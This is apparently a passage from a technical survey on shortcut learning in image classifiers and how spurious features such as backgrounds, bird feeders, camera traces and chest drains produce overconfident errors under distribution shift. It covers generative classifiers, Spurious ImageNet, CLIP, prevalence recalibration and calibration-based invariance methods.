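The first bound holds for some head that ignores the core feature, and the second for every head that ignores the spurious one. When misaligned images are rare enough, using the shortcut therefore requires a smaller weight norm. By their theorem, a sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the images in its worst group, where a group combines a label with a background. The proof requires that at most about one image in 2,000 is misaligned, but in simulations the effect appeared at one in ten and disappeared when half of the images were misaligned.

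Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues took features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained heads on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Heads large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with gender, widening a small network raised worst-group error from 25.6% to over 60%.

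These experiments already gave the misaligned images more weight in the loss. This weighting stops helping once a model fits every training image, because it doesn't change the max-margin classifier. The study measured error rates, not probabilities. It also doesn't imply that bigger pretrained encoders rely more on shortcuts, since it varied the size of the part being trained while keeping the training data the same.

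### A comparison with generative classifiers

If shortcuts arise because the loss on aligned images nearly vanishes, a training objective without this property should produce fewer of them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this with generative classifiers. Such a model learns how probable an image is for each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and obtains the class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

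$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

To model a picture of a cow on grass, it has to account for the cow as well as the grass. For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The chosen class is the one for which the model removes the noise most accurately. They compared these with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on familiar data, ordinary / generative (%) | Accuracy on worst group or shifted data, ordinary / generative (%) |
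|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 96.8 | 32.2 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 91.2 | 50.5 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2 / 98.3 | 78.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 / 62.8 | 27.5 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 90.6 / 79.8 | 53.3 / 61.4 |

Part of the generative models' advantage may come from being better classifiers in general. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were also more accurate on familiar data, and their accuracy under shift was about what their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers from each class reached 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, almost as high as the generative model's 69.4%.

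The proposed mechanism has more direct support, though only from text. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each comment influenced the weight updates during training. In the ordinary classifier, the majority group's influence quickly vanished and the minority group's later decayed, while in the generative classifier both persisted. Adding an objective to model the text without conditioning on the label left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, which suggests that the benefit comes from modeling the data *given the class*, not from learning richer features.

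Generative classifiers also favor features that vary little within a class, which may not be the core ones. In linear discriminant analysis, the simplest kind, an independent feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. For example, a core feature with means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets a weight of about 89. A spurious feature that is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time gets about 4.4, so it hardly counts. If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier relies on the two features almost equally. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the same increase in noise made the generative method worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

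All of the compared models were trained from scratch. Li and colleagues say that classifying images with diffusion models takes an impractical amount of computation. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so it remains unknown whether generative classifiers would also make fewer confident errors. For pretrained classifiers, the comparison matters mainly as evidence that shortcuts depend on the training objective as well as the data.

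### Bird feeders, graffiti and water jets

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found hundreds of spurious features in ImageNet, which, unlike Waterbirds, was not built to contain them. They looked for *harmful* ones, meaning those that can make a classifier predict a class even when the object is absent.

Their search started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, because images optimized for such a network show recognizable objects instead of noise. Recall that a class's logit is a sum of features multiplied by weights. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues recorded these products for all training images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. This splits the logit into a constant and one contribution $\alpha_{k,l}$ per direction:

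$$z_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_{k,l}(x).$$

For "hummingbird", one direction corresponded to the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the class's training images. To see what a direction responds to, they started from a plain gray image and changed it to maximize $\alpha_{k,l}$. They did this for the 128 directions with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird, the feature was probably harmful.

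A human labeler then viewed each of these ten synthetic images next to the five training images with the largest contribution, along with heatmaps of the regions responsible. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the selection, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

To test classifiers on real pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of these features, each for a different class. They ranked pictures from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, by each feature's contribution and chose 75 per feature. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the feature but not the class. The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 7,500 pictures of things like feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and eucalyptus without koalas.

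The test compares these pictures with ordinary test images of the class. Its score is the AUC, the chance that a random hummingbird image gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random image of a feeder without a hummingbird. A classifier that ignores feeders should score close to 1. The robust ResNet-50 averaged only 0.630 over the 100 classes. Standard networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet did better, mostly between 0.75 and 0.88, but all of them depended on the spurious features. Since these features were found using a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues attribute them mainly to the training set.

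Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger version with about 22,000 classes, usually helped:

| Model | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | not tested |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k probably helps because flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that dataset, so treating them as evidence for "flagpole", "hummingbird" or "koala" increases a model's loss. Fine-tuning on 1,000 classes removes those labels, and most models then lost part of the gain. In two Swin Transformers, however, the score rose during fine-tuning, in one case from 0.808 to 0.877. Some classes improved little even with ImageNet-21k pretraining. US flags still strongly affected "flagpole", and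 storefronts still strongly affected "bookshop".

These scores do not show how often shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use, because a picture entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had assigned it to the class. They don't measure calibration either, since a model that gives feeders a "hummingbird" probability of 0.90 and real hummingbirds 0.99 has a perfect AUC, as does one that gives feeders 0.01 and hummingbirds 0.99. Many of the pictures show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so no label is correct. Classifiers also mislabeled some pictures that do show one. Some feeders have bees on them, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, but several classifiers predicted "hummingbird". Water jets appear with both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats in the training set, and classifiers labeled many fountains "fireboat".

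Other tests disturb the spurious feature instead of showing it alone. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to spurious background regions. For one spurious feature of the loggerhead, a sea turtle, this cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1% and a CLIP model's from 84.6% to 30.8%. These are selected examples, and some of the drop may come from the noise itself rather than from losing the background. Still, together with the feeder pictures, they suggest that a spurious feature can affect a prediction both when it appears without the object and when it is missing.

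### What a new task inherits from pretraining

Most users don't need ImageNet's classes, so its spurious features matter to them only if they remain in the encoder. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan et al., 2023) examines three frozen encoders on Waterbirds: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and the self-supervised DINOv2. A linear layer could predict the background well from each encoder's features, in addition to the type of bird. An ordinary linear head on the ResNet-50 reached 83.1% accuracy overall but only 60.2% on the worst group.

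That is still nearly twice the 32.2% that Li and colleagues report for ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch. The two studies used different training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pretraining supplies core features that a network can't learn from 4,795 images alone.

Removing the background from the frozen features proved difficult. Darbinyan and colleagues estimated how much each feature depended on the bird's pixels and how much on the background's. Keeping the 100 ResNet-50 features most specific to the bird raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. Discarding DINOv2 features this way made the head worse, probably because most of them respond to both bird and background. A linear transformation trained to separate the two did better, bringing ResNet-50 to 78.7%, but it needed background labels for the training images. A head trained on equal numbers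 of land and water backgrounds reached about 83% with the original features, so much of the dependence on the background came from the head.

Fine-tuning the whole network can also change which spurious features it uses. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares ResNet-50s fine-tuned on Waterbirds after ImageNet pretraining with ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds alone. The researchers trained many models on random subsets of the training images and estimated how much each training image affected each test prediction. They then searched for groups of test images on which the two kinds of model relied on different training images for their predictions. One group consisted of yellow landbirds, and another of landbirds with human faces in the background.

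Shah and colleagues tested both cues by adding them to other pictures. A small yellow square raised the average "landbird" probability by about 12 points in the models trained from scratch but lowered it slightly in the pretrained ones. A human face raised it by up to 4 points in the pretrained models and had almost no effect in the others. Pretraining had therefore removed the yellow-square shortcut but added a weaker one based on faces. Faces might matter because ImageNet contains many people, so a pretrained encoder would have features that respond to them.

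A second comparison was between networks trained from scratch on 17 groups of animals, with and without data augmentation. Augmenting with random crops and mirror images raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but also strengthened two shortcuts. Overlaying a faint spider web raised the "spider" probability by more than 10 points in networks trained with augmentation and by about 1 point in those trained without it. Yellow polka dots had a similar effect on "salamander". A random crop may cut off the spider and leave only its web, still labeled "spider", so training for invariance to cropping can teach a spurious feature. Shah and colleagues measured changes in softmax probabilities, which are closer to a measure of confidence than accuracy is, but a 10-point change doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high before or after it.

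### How much CLIP depends on backgrounds

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of classes, but backgrounds affect it as well. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on the Waterbirds dataset, OpenAI's model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it classified 99.1% correctly on land and 90.5% on water. These pictures are composites, and a duck pasted into a forest might be harder to recognize for reasons other than the missing water.

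CounterAnimal, a dataset from the 2024 paper *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, consists of unedited photographs rather than pasted images, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the dataset covers 45 animals that are also ImageNet classes, and that its photographs are split into a *common* part with typical backgrounds and an *uncommon* part with atypical ones, such as polar bears on grass. CounterAnimal was designed to expose biases in CLIP that tests on ImageNet had missed, and the original paper reported lower accuracy on the uncommon part.

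Researchers disagree about whether backgrounds cause this gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain it, since photographs of polar bears on grass and on snow can also differ in the animal's size, its pose, or whether it stands behind a fence. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that dividing pictures by accuracy may separate easy ones from hard ones instead of common backgrounds from uncommon ones. It estimated how much the animal and the background each contributed to the predictions of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, and attributed only a small fraction of the errors to the background.

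That estimate isn't conclusive, because it depends on the method used to assign responsibility to image regions. But it does mean the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal doesn't measure background reliance. The Waterbirds result is better evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds, because there the background varies independently of the bird's pose and size.

CLIP may nevertheless depend less on spurious features than many other models. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well the class scores of several CLIP models separated true members of a class from misleading pictures, including 50 cases from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP did better than linear classifiers on spurious features, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. It did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with words written in the picture. This test and the AUC on Spurious ImageNet measure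 how class scores rank images, the Waterbirds and CounterAnimal comparisons measure accuracy, and none of them measures calibration.

### Whether more data removes the problem

Some evidence suggests that classifiers rely less on shortcuts as training sets grow and include more exceptions, such as cows on beaches. In the max-margin example, the background weight falls as the number of exceptions grows. In simulations by Li and colleagues, an ordinary classifier with a clean core feature relied heavily on the spurious feature until it had thousands of examples. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also reduced the influence of feeders and flags.

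Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same sources would not change the proportion of cows on grass. When the core feature is noisy, this proportion determines whether a classifier has to memorize less by relying on the core feature or the spurious one. More images also help little if no label distinguishes the spurious feature from the class. On Spurious ImageNet, models pretrained on up to 2 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored between 0.858 and 0.912. This was no better than the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has far fewer images but a detailed list of classes.

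The larger version of ImageNet, ImageNet-21k, made the problem worse in one respect. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. People photograph different kinds of objects, and store the pictures, in different ways. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and class was 0.067 in ImageNet-21k and 0.047 in the 1,000-class version. Both values are small, but the encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to such traces.

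Stojnić and colleagues measured sensitivity to compression by classifying each test image by its most similar training images. They first gave the training images of the correct class the same compression as the test image and all the others a different one. Then they swapped the two, so that only the training images of the wrong classes matched the test image's compression. If accuracy differs between the two cases, compression has influenced which images the encoder represents as similar.

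The published encoders also differed somewhat in their training, so Stojnić and colleagues manipulated the correlation directly. They assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of images that used it. About 45 classes shared each setting, so knowing an image's setting can rule out most classes but can't identify the right one. As the correlation grew stronger, ResNet-50s trained on these images became more sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and the make of the camera, neither of which had been manipulated. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. Ordinary test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, so they would make such a shortcut look like an improvement.

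Training on captioned images gave similar results. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and trained models on them with CLIP's method. The sets differed in how strongly the camera settings were associated with the topic of the caption. The stronger the association, the more the camera interfered with the models' ability to recognize the content.

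The self-supervised DINO models were less sensitive than encoders trained with labels or captions, but not fully invariant. DINOv2's training includes blurring, color changes and conversion to grayscale, which partly destroy these traces. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same three augmentations to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its sensitivity dropped sharply, and its accuracy on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 34.5% to 37.7%. Some of that gain may have come from the model relying less on color and fine texture in general, since drawings often lack both. The study measured how well encoders classify and retrieve images, not their calibration, so it doesn't show whether a familiar camera makes a wrong answer more confident.

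## How a shortcut becomes a confident error

A shortcut can make a classifier overconfident even if nothing has inflated its logits. When the background helps predict which animal is in a training image, a classifier that uses the background can have the right confidence on the training images. Its confidence will be wrong on images where the relationship between background and animal is different.

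### What the background adds to the log-odds

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and about 2.2 at $p = 0.9$. In a two-class model, they equal the difference between the two logits. Let $c$ stand for the core features of an image and $s$ for the spurious one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid c, s)}{P(y{=}0 \mid c, s)} = \ln\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid c)}{P(y{=}0 \mid c)} + \ln\frac{P(s \mid y{=}1, c)}{P(s \mid y{=}0, c)}.$$

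The first term on the right is the evidence from the animal alone, and the second is what the background adds. If $c$ and $s$ are independent given the label, the second term is the same for every animal on that background. For this case, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that the log-odds from $c$ and from $s$ add, minus the log-odds of the class itself, which would otherwise count twice.

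Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A sand background then adds $\ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$ to the log-odds of "cow". If the animal in a beach photograph would alone give "cow" a probability of 0.7, or log-odds of 0.85, the sand brings the log-odds down to about −2.1, and the classifier answers "camel" with a confidence of 0.89. If cows and camels are equally common on sand in the new images, that answer is right for only 30% of such photographs.

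When the view of the animal is clearer, so that this evidence alone would give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the model answers "cow" with 0.84 confidence, which is correct but underconfident. The shortcut therefore produces confident errors mainly when the core evidence is weak, for example because the animal is small or partly hidden.

Temperature scaling can't remove the unwanted term, because it divides the evidence from the animal and from the background by the same number. At $T = 2$, the classifier still labels the unclear picture "camel", now with a confidence of 0.74. A correction would have to add 2.94 to the log-odds of "cow" on sand and subtract 2.94 on grass.

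Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, derive the corresponding term for any number of classes, assuming that each image has exactly one background. If $P(k, a)$ is the share of training images that show class $k$ on background $a$, the optimal logit for class $k$ on the training data equals the logit that is optimal when all combinations of class and background count equally, plus $\ln P(k, a)$. In the example, cows on sand make up 2.5% of the training images and camels on sand 47.5%, so the two logarithms again differ by 2.94.

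A synthetic experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how far accuracy can fall. The core feature matched the label in 75% of cases everywhere. The spurious feature matched it in 95% of cases in one training set and 70% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. An ordinary network was right on 9.9% of the test cases. The paper doesn't report the network's confidence, but one can calculate it for a model that is perfectly calibrated on the two training sets combined. If they are equally large, the spurious feature matches the label in 82.5% of the training cases, so such a model always follows it:

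| Core and spurious feature | Confidence | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the same label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Point to different labels | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 70% |

Its mean confidence on the test cases would be 0.71, but its accuracy would be only 0.10. The model was calibrated before the correlation changed, so all of this overconfidence comes from that change.

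### When the share of sick patients changes

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a classifier can use it to recognize patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. This shortcut doesn't help with untreated patients, for whom the classifier would be most useful.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe this shortcut as a calibration problem. They cite earlier work showing that ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group of patients, here those with and those without a drain. A model calibrated within a group has to match the group's prevalence, the share of its members who are sick. If the prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, a disease score of $r$ should become

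$$r^* = \frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r + \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}.$$

This formula adds the change in the log-odds of the prevalence to the log-odds of the score. It holds if only the prevalence changes, while sick and healthy patients with drains each still look like their counterparts in the training set.

Suppose 75% of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, and the model gives a new patient with a drain a score of 0.9. If the prevalence among patients with a drain falls to 50%, the true probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If it falls to 25%, the probability is 0.5.

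For patients without a drain, the prevalence in training might be 25%. If it rises to 50%, the disease scores in this group are too low, and Kina and Petersen call the model underconfident there. But confidence in the predicted class can be too high in the same group, because a low disease score is a confident "no disease":

| Group | Disease score | Answer | Confidence | Chance that the answer is right at 50% prevalence |
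|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.9 | disease | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Drain | 0.6 | disease | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Drain | 0.4 | no disease | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| No drain | 0.1 | no disease | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| No drain | 0.4 | no disease | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| No drain | 0.6 | disease | 0.6 | 0.82 |

Both in patients with a drain and in those without one, the model is overconfident when its answer agrees with the shortcut and underconfident when its answer goes against it. The model can therefore be confident when it misses a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain, even though it is underconfident about disease in that group.

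### An experiment with chest drains

Kina and Petersen tested this account on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. They selected training images so that 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of patients without a pneumothorax did not. The training sets had 2,307 images from CheXpert and 8,460 from SIIM-ACR. Each collection also had 100 test images, balanced across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.

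The study used three classifiers. One was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The other two were frozen medical encoders with new heads, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. According to their documentation, neither medical encoder was pretrained on the two collections. The study measures AUROC for disease, not for failure detection. This AUROC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one.

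The DenseNet's AUROC on CheXpert fell from 0.995 on aligned images (sick patients with a drain and healthy ones without) to 0.226 on misaligned ones. This is far below chance, so healthy patients with a drain usually got higher disease scores than sick patients without one. On SIIM-ACR, the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.496.

A model can use evidence from the lungs and still do this badly. Suppose this evidence is calibrated, its log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread for sick and healthy patients, and it would give an AUROC of 0.77 on its own. If 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one are sick, a drain adds $\ln 3$ to the log-odds and its absence subtracts $\ln 3$. The AUROC is then 0.987 on aligned images and 0.226 on misaligned ones, close to the measured values. For the frozen encoders, the same calculation predicts a much larger gap than the study found,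 perhaps because drains are harder to detect from their features.

To undo the shift, Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without a drain. For each group, they fitted a smooth curve from old scores to new ones on validation images, weighting sick and healthy patients equally so that both drain groups had a prevalence of 50%. A single curve for all patients would have left the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but two curves can move one group's scores relative to the other's.

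| CheXpert classifier | AUROC before, aligned / misaligned | AUROC after, aligned / misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fine-tuned | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 / 0.568 | 0.757 / 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 / 0.642 | 0.730 / 0.893 |

The recalibration uses only the model's score and whether the image shows a drain, so the DenseNet's score must already have contained evidence about the lungs. Kina and Petersen conclude that the main problem was the head rather than the features. This fits the earlier finding on Waterbirds that a head trained on balanced backgrounds recovers much of the lost accuracy. However, an AUROC of 0.73 is modest, and the features may still contain less information about the lungs than they would have without the drains.

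Both frozen encoders did better on misaligned than on aligned images after recalibration. The correction may have overshot, so that a drain now lowered the score too much. Another possible reason is that a drain helps the lung expand again, which could make the disease harder to see in treated patients.

The study also tried a training penalty that discourages any difference in average score between patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, one version reached 0.773 on aligned and 0.890 on misaligned images, slightly better than recalibration. Recalibrating these models afterward made them slightly worse, and Kina and Petersen don't explain why.

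There is little direct evidence about calibration. A reliability diagram for one MedImageInsight classifier shows disease scores that are too high for images with a drain and too low for those without one, but the paper reports no ECE. The test sets are also small. If each AUROC is computed from 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. Repeating the training ten times, as the study did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty if the test images stay the same.

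Both collections concern the same shortcut, and the CheXpert experiment may exaggerate its effect. CheXpert has no drain labels, so Kina and Petersen trained another DenseNet to detect drains and kept only the images it scored very high or very low. Drains in these images are probably easier to detect than usual.

To use the recalibration, a hospital would have to know whether each new patient has a drain. The study's drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and each mistake would apply the wrong recalibration curve. The hospital would also lose performance on aligned patients, for whom the DenseNet's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. If 75% of the hospital's patients with a drain are sick, the original scores are already calibrated, and equalizing the prevalence turns a correct 0.9 into 0.75. The right target is each group's prevalence where the model will be used, which the hospital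 may not know.

### How an average hides the problem

An ordinary calibration test may not detect this overconfidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every image. Its accuracy is 0.9 on the 80% of images that are aligned and 0.4 on the other 20%. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the ECE is zero, although the model is overconfident by 0.4 on misaligned images. If the share of misaligned images rises to 60%, accuracy falls to 0.6 and the ECE rises to 0.2, with no change in the model.

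Training fits the model's confidence to the mix of aligned and misaligned images in the training set, so its confidence errors on the two groups cancel out on any test set with the same mix. In the synthetic experiment described earlier, the calibrated model would be right on all aligned training cases and wrong on all misaligned ones, yet its ECE would be zero.

Calibration by group helps only with the right groups. A model can be calibrated both among patients with a drain and among those without, as long as the prevalences stay the same, and still be badly overconfident on misaligned patients. Whether a patient is misaligned depends on the diagnosis, so a test needs labeled images to find these cases.

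In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, although everyone in one part of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other part does. They split the expected Brier score into miscalibration, unavoidable uncertainty and a *grouping loss*, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among images with the same score. To estimate at least part of the grouping loss, they divide images with similar scores into regions of feature space and compare how frequent the label is in each region. They find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably on shifted data.

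Grouping loss includes only differences that can be detected from the image. In the synthetic experiment, the two features are the only information available, so the model that is optimal for the training mix has no grouping loss despite its shortcut. In a clear photograph of a cow on a beach, the animal is visible, so the avoidable error does count towards grouping loss. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) takes a more direct approach by measuring calibration error along a variable that the analyst chooses. This could be the background, but only if the analyst already suspects it.

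Some evidence from text classification suggests that models with low ECE can rely heavily on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five language models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if one of the three words that influenced it most was also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, BERT used shortcuts in 67% of its predictions and had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 54% and 0.22 for BART. On a task about types of questions, however, BERT had both the highest share of shortcuts and the highest ECE. The definition of a shortcut also covers legitimate evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that a low ECE doesn't rule out shortcuts.

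### Calibration in many environments at once

If a spurious feature's correlation with the label differs between hospitals, a classifier that relies on that feature should be miscalibrated in at least one of them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem based on this idea in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They call a classifier invariant if a given score corresponds to the same true probability in every environment, such as every hospital. This differs from transformation invariance, which means that the score stays the same when the image is, for example, rotated.

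A classifier that is calibrated in all environments has this invariance. An invariant classifier may be miscalibrated, but applying the same correction in every environment is enough to calibrate it in each of them. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) points out that a model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere is still invariant. Miscalibration alone therefore does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, but miscalibration that differs between environments suggests that it does.

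The theorem applies to a linear classifier with two classes whose prevalence is the same in all environments. Given the label, the features are normally distributed. The distribution of the core features is the same in every environment, while the means and covariances of the spurious features vary. Wald and colleagues prove that if there are $d$ spurious features and the classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ environments, it gives every spurious feature zero weight, except in coincidental cases that I describe below.

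One core and one spurious feature are enough to show why. Let $\mu_c$ be the distance between the two classes' means on the core feature and $\sigma_c^2$ its variance within a class. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ be the same quantities for the spurious feature in environment $i$. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and a prevalence of 50%, a case to which the model assigns log-odds of $t$ has true log-odds of

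$$t \cdot \frac{w_c\,\mu_c + w_s\,\mu_i}{w_c^2\,\sigma_c^2 + w_s^2\,\sigma_i^2}.$$

The model is calibrated in environment $i$ only if the fraction equals 1. Let $\mu_c$, $\sigma_c^2$ and both weights be 1, so the model relies on the spurious feature as much as on the core one:

| Hospital | $\mu_i$ | $\sigma_i^2$ | Fraction | True probability at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
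| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.81 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Hospitals A and B don't expose the shortcut, because the spurious feature separates the classes better in B but is also noisier there. Adding C exposes it, which matches the theorem's requirement of at least three environments for one spurious feature. A third hospital with $\mu_i = \sigma_i^2 = 3$ would not have helped. The theorem excludes such coincidences by assuming that the environments are in "general position", which Wald and colleagues show is true of almost all sets of environments.

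A classifier that gives every patient the average risk would also pass this test, so Wald and colleagues add a penalty for calibration error in each training environment to the ordinary loss. They call this method CLOvE. They first tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color predicts the label in training but the correlation reverses in the test set. Across 300 models trained in three ways, the average ECE in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with test accuracy.

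They also tested more realistic data, including the satellite images of FMoW and the tissue samples of Camelyon17. For networks with ordinary training, the accuracies in unseen environments were:

| Method | FMoW, worst region (%) | Camelyon17, new hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32.6 | 66.7 |
| One correction fitted to all environments together | 33.1 | 71.2 |
| One correction fitted to the worst environment | 37.2 | 71.2 |
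| CLOvE, fine-tuning the top layers | 44.2 | 75.8 |

Discarding spurious features doesn't explain all of these gains. Camelyon17 has two classes, so a correction that preserves the order of the scores can only move the threshold between "tumor" and "no tumor". Moving the threshold alone accounts for about half of the improvement on this dataset. The results also varied a lot between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points without correction and 4.9 with CLOvE. The gain on FMoW is large compared with the variation between runs, but accuracy in a new region doesn't show which features a model uses.

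### From the theorem to deep networks

Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation rather than a full justification for using the method on deep networks. A linear head on a frozen encoder comes closest to the theorem's setting, but its features may not be normally distributed, and many of them respond to both the object and the background. If 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features were spurious, the theorem would require more than 200 environments, far more than the number of hospitals in most medical datasets. The theorem also assumes that prevalence is constant, but it often differs between hospitals.

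The environments must also differ in how the shortcut relates to the label. If every training hospital inserts drains in the same kinds of patients, a model can use the drain and still be calibrated in all of them. It would become miscalibrated only at a hospital with a different practice, or among patients not yet treated.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for memorization. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks that relied on shortcuts often classified even the misaligned training images perfectly, but on new images their accuracy in the worst group was in several cases below 10%. Measuring calibration on the training images would not have revealed this, so a test for shortcuts needs held-out images from every environment, including enough misaligned ones.

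Follow-up experiments by Yoshida and Naganuma give mixed support. They compared ordinary training with five methods that aim for the same relation between score and label in every environment. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training led to much worse calibration once the color correlation reversed, while four of the five methods kept calibration similar. On two sets of natural and drawn images, the picture was less clear. The table gives the variance of ECE across environments, where a lower value means more consistent calibration:

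| Training method | PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | VLCS (four photograph collections) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| IRMv1 | 23.6 | 66.0 |
| IB-IRM | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| PAIR | 6.2 | 33.5 |

No method was clearly more consistent than ordinary training on both datasets, and on PACS the spread of the values for ordinary training was almost as large as their average. The measure is also indirect, because two environments can have the same ECE even when a score of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy in each. This can happen if the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that models are always overconfident, but some of the ImageNet classifiers described earlier were underconfident.

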